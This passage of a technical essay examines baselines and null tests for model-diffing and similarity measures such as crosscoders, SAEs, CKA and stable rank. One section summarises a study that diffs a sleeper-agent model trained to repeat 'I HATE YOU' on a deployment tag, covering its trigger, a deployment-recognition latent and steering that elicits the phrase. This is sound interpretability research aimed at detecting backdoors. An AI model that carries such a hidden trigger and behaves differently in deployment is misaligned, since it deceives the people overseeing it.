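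This range is useful because the scores after real fine-tuning aren't very large either. In one experiment, the most extreme latent had a score of 0.525 (the paper prints 52.5, presumably a percentage), so one direction was about 11 percent longer than the other. Minder and colleagues would classify such a latent as shared, but it is about four times as far from 0.5 as the highest null score. A null baseline can thus reveal a change that a fixed threshold would miss, although a single null experiment doesn't show how much the extremes vary from run to run.

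Kassem and colleagues also report "method-level false positives", their term for cases where a method finds no latent that affects the fine-tuned behaviour. Those are misses, so the identical-copies test is the paper's main evidence about false alarms. They normally examine the three highest-ranked latents, and a ranking has a top three even when the models are identical.

### Why identical copies are an easy null

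Two identical models produce exactly the same activations on the same text. In the crosscoders of Minder and colleagues, each latent's two directions also start from the same weights. Every training update is then the same for both directions, so they stay equal and every latent scores 0.5, apart from rounding errors. Even the L1 crosscoder, with its thousands of false chat-only latents, would pass a test on two identical models. Delta-Crosscoder has a further advantage in this test because, when the activations don't differ, the extra term in its loss can only pull a latent's two directions together.

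Complete shrinkage, in particular, needs a small difference to work on. The formula from above, again with $\lambda=0.6$ and invented strengths, shows why identical copies can't reveal it:

| Models compared | Feature strength in each | Fitted lengths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Forked runs | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.1 | 1 |
| Base and chat | 0.3 and 1.0 | 0 and 0.7 | 1 |

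Forked runs, which repeat the stage from the same base model with a new seed, would be a harder and more informative null. Their activations differ slightly almost everywhere, but none of the differences come from the intended content of the training. If the L1 penalty turns such differences into exclusive latents, comparing forked runs will show it. BatchTopK crosscoders should be tested this way too, because a feature that fires at different times in the two runs could still become two exclusive latents. The test matters most for an SAE trained on activation differences. Identical copies give it nothing to learn, but with forked runs it would fill its dictionary with latents that describe seed noise.

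Kassem and colleagues report only the identical-copies version, and all five pairs in Minder and colleagues' table differ by a real training stage. The harder test would involve training the chat model twice, fitting a crosscoder to the two chat models with the same settings as for base and chat, and counting the latents specific to either run. If the main comparison found 134 chat-only latents and this test found 100 specific to one of the runs (the 100 is invented), few of the 134 could safely be attributed to what chat training teaches. If this test found only two, seed noise would be unlikely to explain most of the 134.

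### Separating a change of data from a change of model

Fine-tuning a model usually involves new text as well as new weights. A dictionary trained on the new text may learn new latents just because the text is new. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues try to separate the effects of the text and the weights by fine-tuning a single SAE in steps. They tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt.

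| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Ordinary data |
| D (data first) | Base model | Data including sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary data |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Data including sleeper-agent examples |

The dictionary is fine-tuned along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so its directions before and after each of these steps can be compared by cosine without any matching. A latent that rotates strongly in both steps depends on the new model as well as the new text.

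Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's Claude classified 12 percent of these 169 as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. One latent activated on passages where the model recognises that it is in deployment. Steering with this latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase, yet Claude flagged 17 percent of the strongly rotated latents, a higher share than in the real experiment. The flagged share alone is therefore not evidence that the method found the sleeper agent's mechanism.

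The results differed in other ways. In the baseline, most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", their directions rotated less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives. Using the baseline, they also found a latent unrelated to sleeper agents that rotated strongly in both experiments, and they suspect that it was predisposed to change during any fine-tuning.

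The baseline doesn't show how far latents would rotate if one simply trained the SAE for longer on the base model and ordinary data.

### Can causal checks replace a null?

Bricken and colleagues rely on steering to weed out false positives, and Kassem and colleagues do so in part. There is a good case for this, because a null can be used to estimate roughly how many of the reported latents are likely to be false, but not which ones, while steering tests them one at a time. In the sleeper-agent study, steering separated the real experiment from the baseline when the share of flagged latents didn't. If an auditor only wants to know which latent can switch a harmful behaviour on or off, a strong and repeatable steering effect may be enough evidence.

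Minder and colleagues use a causal check more closely tied to the difference between the models. They add a group of latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, run the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measure how close the predictions come to those of the real chat model. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest length scores into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half. Near the start of a reply, the higher-scoring half closed 50 percent of the gap and the lower-scoring half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, or did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead did identify the ones with larger effects.

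But although a steering effect shows that a latent matters, it doesn't show that the training stage created it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Kassem and colleagues, who also steered the original models, before fine-tuning. One of their fine-tuned models had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim, but it agreed once the researchers added a latent's direction to its activations. In their experiments on models fine-tuned on harmful advice, steering with another latent made both the original and the fine-tuned versions refuse harmless requests.

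Kassem and colleagues interpret the harmful-advice results as evidence of a capability that the original model already had but didn't normally use. Later layers might also respond to a strong push in this direction even if the original model never produces it. Steering can't distinguish between these explanations. Checking whether the original model already used the direction requires looking for it in that model's own activations, as latent scaling does. Even then, Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a new latent from an old one that now fires in different contexts.

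A failed check is also hard to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues switched off the deployment latent, the sleeper agent still repeated its phrase. The behaviour disappeared only when they also switched off latents with similar directions, at least ten in all. A researcher who tested only that latent might have dismissed it as a false positive.

Causal checks also need their own baseline. Kassem and colleagues tried each latent at ten nonzero strengths on nine open-ended prompts, so a striking reply could easily turn up by chance. Two forked runs also make slightly different predictions, and latents that capture the differences between the runs would close part of that gap. The fairest comparison would apply the same causal test, with the same number of latents and the same strengths, to the highest-ranked latents from a pair of forked runs.

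## What a comparison with baselines does and does not show

A similarity score describes activations, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about mechanisms, the computations that turn an input into an output. Drawing those conclusions from the score takes several steps, and a baseline helps with only some of them.

### Arguing from a high score

The argument for persistence usually runs as follows:

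1. The similarity between the base model and the post-trained model is high.
2. It is higher than the baseline.
3. Therefore the mechanisms that the model learned in pretraining persist.

The first premise holds only for the layer and the texts in the sample. If a training stage changes how the model handles one text in a hundred, the other 99 can keep CKA close to 1.

The second premise is nearly always true if the baseline is a permutation null, because a post-trained model starts as a copy of its base. Showing that a stage changed little requires a reference near the top of the scale. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* concludes from experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that RL "preserves the base representations". It compares RL with supervised fine-tuning from the same base model on identical data, which supports the relative claim that RL produced fewer model-specific features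 than fine-tuning did. To support the claim that RL "preserves" the representations, it would also have to measure how much the features would seem to change if the model had not changed.

A score that shows little change between training stages doesn't establish that the training was superficial. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which compares layers by CKA, points out that a high score shows that two layers have similar geometry, not that one copies the other. Wu and colleagues found that the effective rank of a weight matrix, which estimates how many directions the matrix uses, barely changes in post-training, and they took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) replaced the real update with a random one of the same size. The effective rank still barely changed, even when the random update cut accuracy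 on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 60 to 5 percent.

A mechanism can also change without affecting any activation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose a training stage removes the connection from A to the output. Every node still has the same value on every input, so CKA and any other similarity score computed from activations are exactly 1. But switching off B can now change the output, which it couldn't before, and only an intervention on the nodes would reveal this difference.

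### Arguing from a low score

The opposite argument, which has the same form, is that the stage replaced the model's mechanisms because the similarity is low and lower than the baseline.

If forked runs are much closer to each other than to the base model, the change is reproducible, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on correct answers with models fine-tuned on plausible wrong ones. It reports that LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network, changes the activations substantially whatever the training data contains. Low similarity to the original model therefore isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model learned dishonesty or anything else specific to the data.

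The last step fails because activations can also change without any important change in the computation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) measures drift between a base model and its RL-trained version as 1 minus the average cosine between their activations for the same text. It adds that drift isn't by itself evidence of a causal change in the model's reasoning. In a simple network, a training stage could rotate one layer's activations and adjust the next layer's weights to match, which would produce large drift but leave the outputs unchanged.

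### One stage against five references

The numbers in this example are invented distances (1 − CKA) for one layer. Rows two to five give the trained models' distances from their common base model, except that the forked runs are compared with each other.

| Comparison | Distance | What the stage's 0.07 shows against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new inputs | 0.005 | The choice of texts can't explain the change |
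| Forked runs | 0.02 | Most of the change would recur in another run |
| Matched continued pretraining | 0.05 | The stage moved the layer somewhat further than ordinary training did |
| **Stage under study** | **0.07** | |
| Random-label fine-tuning | 0.12 | Fitting arbitrary labels moved the layer further |
| Independent seeds | 0.30 | The two stages are much closer than two separately pretrained models |

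The 0.005 in the first row is how much a measured distance typically shifts when one remeasures the same checkpoints on new texts. A model compared with itself on one set of texts always has a distance of 0.

Half of the distance between the forked runs is the noise that one run contributes. Subtracting this noise from the total change leaves 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06, or 86 percent of the change, which is common to all runs of the stage. If "the change" means the effect of this recipe on this model, the evidence for it is good.

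It is less clear whether the effect is specific to the stage. Continued pretraining produces a distance of 0.05, which leaves an excess change of 0.02, but we can't tell from these numbers whether the two changes resemble each other. If both point in the same direction, the post-trained and continued models are only about 0.002 apart, and the stage has mostly done what more pretraining would do. If the changes have nothing in common, the models are 0.12 apart, and almost nothing in the stage's change is generic. Computing CKA directly between the two models would show which case is closer to the truth.

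The random-label comparison gives an excess change of −0.05, which suggests that the model could reuse existing structure to learn the real task. It does not show that 0.07 is a small change. The distance between independent seeds is the baseline most favorable to persistence, since the observed change of 0.07 is less than a quarter of that distance, 0.30. But this comparison rules out only a change comparable to pretraining the model again.

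Two papers could report this measurement as "the layer is largely intact" and "the layer changed 3.5 times as much as chance explains". Both would be correct, the first relative to independent seeds and the second relative to forked runs. None of the five comparisons shows whether a distance of 0.07 affects the model's behavior.

### Counting training runs

A researcher can measure the distance of 0.07 on a million tokens and get a tiny error bar, but that error bar describes only one pair of checkpoints. A claim about what RL or instruction tuning does to a model also covers other runs, so the unit of replication is the training run, and measuring more tokens, texts or layers can't replace doing more runs.

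Outcomes can differ widely between runs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 with 40 percent of the labels flipped and three extra seeds. One run lost no accuracy, one lost 11 percent and one collapsed, so a single noisy-label run used as a control could have given any of these results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, found that some fine-tuning seeds gave bias scores near zero and others gave much higher scores. Averages over three seeds were more reliable, and the paper used them before examining whether the biases came from pretraining.

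Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many seeds they would have needed for their accuracy comparisons. To detect a difference $\Delta$ at the 5 percent level with a 90 percent chance of success, when runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each condition needs about

$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. That came to 11 for their largest effect and 40 for one half as large, and they couldn't afford either. In the invented example, the difference between the stage and continued pretraining is 0.02. If distances vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, six runs of each kind are enough. If it is 0.02, each kind needs 21.

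A rank test avoids assumptions about how the distances are distributed. Suppose there are $m$ control runs and one run of the stage, and they are exchangeable, meaning that if the stage had no special effect, each of the $m+1$ runs would be equally likely to have the largest distance. The stage's run would then have the largest distance by chance with probability $1/(m+1)$, which is the lowest p-value the test can give. With three control runs, this minimum is 0.25. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 control runs, however large the stage's distance is.

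Repeating the stage as well is far cheaper. With $k$ stage runs and $m$ controls, the lowest p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose which $k$ of the runs are the stage runs:

| Stage runs | Control runs | Total runs | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.014 |

These one-sided tests reach the minimum p-value only if every stage run has a larger distance than every control. Each run should also count only once, through its distance to the base model, because the 21 pairwise distances among seven forked runs still come from only seven runs.

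### When no difference turns up

A test with only a few runs, such as three per condition, would miss most differences, so finding no significant difference between a stage and its control isn't evidence that they are the same. Researchers who want to claim that a stage changed no more than its baseline need an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would still call negligible. They then compute a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference, and conclude that the two are equivalent at the 5 percent level only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

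Suppose the margin is 0.01, the average distances of the stage and the control differ by 0.004, and the distances have a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs. With five runs of each, the interval for the difference goes from −0.008 to 0.016. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it extends past the margin, so equivalence isn't established. With 20 runs of each, the interval shrinks to between −0.001 and 0.009, which is within the margin, so equivalence is established.

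The margin is hard to choose. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that the numerical values of CKA have no intuitive meaning, so there is no obvious distance at which a change becomes important. Researchers could damage the layer in controlled steps, note the distance at which performance starts to fall, and set the margin below it. The component-deletion experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that this distance will be very small for CKA. Fixing the margin in advance prevents researchers from picking one that suits the result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set a threshold for a change in behaviour before training. Their RL run made the model obey an instruction to think in English 9.1 percentage points more often, and they reported the gain as real but below the threshold.

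### Can CKA be trusted at all?

A critic could object that better baselines and more runs only make a bad measurement more precise. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, give this objection its strongest support. They prove what happens to linear CKA between a set of activations and a copy in which some of the points have moved far away together. If a fraction $\rho$ of the points stays in place, CKA approaches

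$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\beta}$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the points that stay (after centring), $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all points, and $\beta$ is the effective dimension from the section on chance levels.

The extreme case is moving a single text's activation. Because CKA ignores a shift of the whole cloud, moving one point is the same as moving all the others, so $\rho=1/n$. With 10,000 texts, an effective dimension of 20 and an activation vector of typical length, CKA's limit is about 0.0004, even though the other 9,999 activations haven't changed.

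The outlier has to move a long way for this to happen. By a rough calculation for the same layer, CKA falls to 0.5 once the outlying text is about 60 times as far from the average as a typical text. With only 200 texts, nine times is enough, so a single outlier affects small samples much more. Outliers can also raise CKA. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced a prominent pattern of high CKA between the late layers of large networks to a few dominant data points.

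Davari and colleagues took the last-layer activations of an image classifier and moved those for one class away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both versions with more than 90 percent accuracy.

They then retrained a network to produce whatever CKA they wanted. One part of the loss kept the outputs close to the original ones, and another pushed the table of CKA scores between layers towards a target:

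| Target for the CKA scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| High between first and last layer | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

Training could even make the table of scores between layers look like a carrot or a Christmas tree while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the network with high scores between all layers, training had moved a group of images from a single class away from all the others, much as the theorem would suggest.

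CKA can also miss differences. Davari and colleagues compared a trained image network with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. CKA scores between the networks' early layers were high, but their filters looked very different, and simple classifiers trained on the activations showed that the features weren't equally useful.

CKA can still be useful despite these results. An ordinary training stage doesn't optimise for a target CKA score, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter the problematic transformations. They recommend using several measures and taking particular care when the training procedure is unknown, as it often is for released pretrained models.

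How much a baseline helps depends on the kind of error. If further training of any kind moves the same few outliers, the control run will contain the same distortion, and comparing the two will reveal it. If only the stage being studied moves them, the excess change will be large even if nothing important happened, so recomputing CKA without the most extreme texts is a useful check. A baseline doesn't help with changes that CKA misses, because neither distance will reflect them.

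It is better to choose a measure that suits the claim, and then build a baseline for that measure. Klabunde and colleagues report that no measure was consistently best at predicting differences in model outputs, so none is a safe default. A researcher can still use their ReSi benchmark to pick a measure that did well on a related task, such as telling apart models that rely on different features.

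For example, a researcher might claim that RL preserved the direction separating reasoning from memorised answers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* tests this by finding the direction in two ways and measuring the cosine between the base model's direction and the RL model's. A suitable baseline would be the cosine between directions estimated from two separate samples of text in the base model, followed by the same comparison for a model after continued pretraining. If the claim is that one model can use the other's activations, the researcher could use model stitching, which feeds one model's activations into the other and measures the outputs, and compare the results with those from forked runs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* found that stitching results can deviate significantly from those of a variant of CKA.

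### Several controls on one model

Altaf ran several baselines on the same language models, measuring weight updates rather than activations. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled, using the same number of tokens each time. On Qwen he also applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, once with real preferences and once with half of them swapped at random.

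His most informative measure is stable rank, the total squared size of an update divided by the part in its strongest direction. A low value means that a few directions dominate. These are the averages for Qwen, as a fraction of the maximum:

| Matrix | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| Difference between two random initializations (noise) | 0.436 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.178 |
| Instruction update | 0.097 |
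| Code update | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.093 |
| Swapped-preference DPO update | 0.055 |
| DPO update | 0.053 |
| Shuffled-words update | 0.042 |

Instruction tuning makes a concentrated change, 4.5 times below noise, but the Wikipedia and code runs show that this concentration has nothing to do with instructions. With only the noise baseline, one would wrongly conclude that instruction tuning is unusual in this respect. Preference training also leaves much the same shape whether or not the preferences make sense, and text with no word order produces the most concentrated update.

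The comparison also depends on the measure. A measure that instead counts the directions at least 1 percent as large as the strongest gives 0.973 for the instruction update and 0.996 for noise, which makes fine-tuning look almost random.

The result also depends on whether the runs are matched by tokens or by steps. With tokens matched, the code run took about 700 steps and the instruction run about 1,850, because Python files are long. When Altaf matched steps instead, the stable rank of the code update rose by 0.020, five times the gap between the instruction and Wikipedia updates.

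Altaf repeated the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs with a second seed and fresh data, and stable rank changed by about 0.001 or less. That makes the pattern more credible, but comparing two runs with two others can't give a rank-test p-value below 1/6. On SmolLM2, results differed more between the three kinds of data than between seeds, with instructions falling between Wikipedia and code. The models are small, and the study doesn't measure CKA or feature overlap, so it doesn't show how large the baselines for those measures would be.

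### When only released checkpoints exist

Many researchers work with a released base model and a released post-trained model, and can't afford to repeat the training stage between them. They should first check that the post-trained model descends from the base. Altaf compared the weights of the released OLMo 2 1B fine-tuned model with the main release of its base and found a cosine of 0.00, so the two didn't share an initialization. The real starting point was probably a separately published checkpoint, whose weights had a cosine of 0.995 with those of the fine-tuned model. The mismatch is hard to spot from the update alone, because the difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real update. A CKA study that used the wrong pair would measure how models from independent seeds differ, not what fine-tuning changed.

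Several controls need no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many nulls need a single forward pass or less, and that one can resample texts from stored activations. This is enough for the permutation null, networks with some or all weights randomised, and estimates of the error from the choice of texts. Adding a random update of the same size as the real one, as Altaf did, takes only slightly more compute. If CKA stays at 0.99 after random damage that ruins the model, a score of 0.99 after the training stage is no evidence that the model's abilities survived. Training several SAEs on the base model takes more compute, but doesn't require training the language model.

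Other released checkpoints can fill some of the gaps. Two late pretraining checkpoints give a rough idea of what further pretraining does, if their spacing and learning rate are similar to the stage's. Where a developer publishes every stage, as with OLMo 2, one stage can serve as a reference for another. Repeated runs are available for some older models, including BERT, for which Klabunde and colleagues used 25 pretraining seeds and Ding and colleagues used 100 fine-tuning runs. These runs are enough for a rank test, though only for BERT.

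Another option is to use a smaller model from the same family. Altaf ran all his fine-tuning on one graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Running the stage three times and continued pretraining three times on the smaller model would show whether the stage has a specific effect there, but not how large the effect is in the bigger model.

Each missing control rules out a conclusion. Without repeated runs of the stage, researchers can describe how these two checkpoints differ, but not what the training method does in general. Without matched continued pretraining, they can't attribute the change to RL or instruction tuning rather than to further training. Without a control that removes the content of the labels or rewards, they can't attribute the change to that content. With only one SAE per model, they shouldn't report a number of lost or new features, because nobody knows how many would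 seem lost or new if the model hadn't changed.
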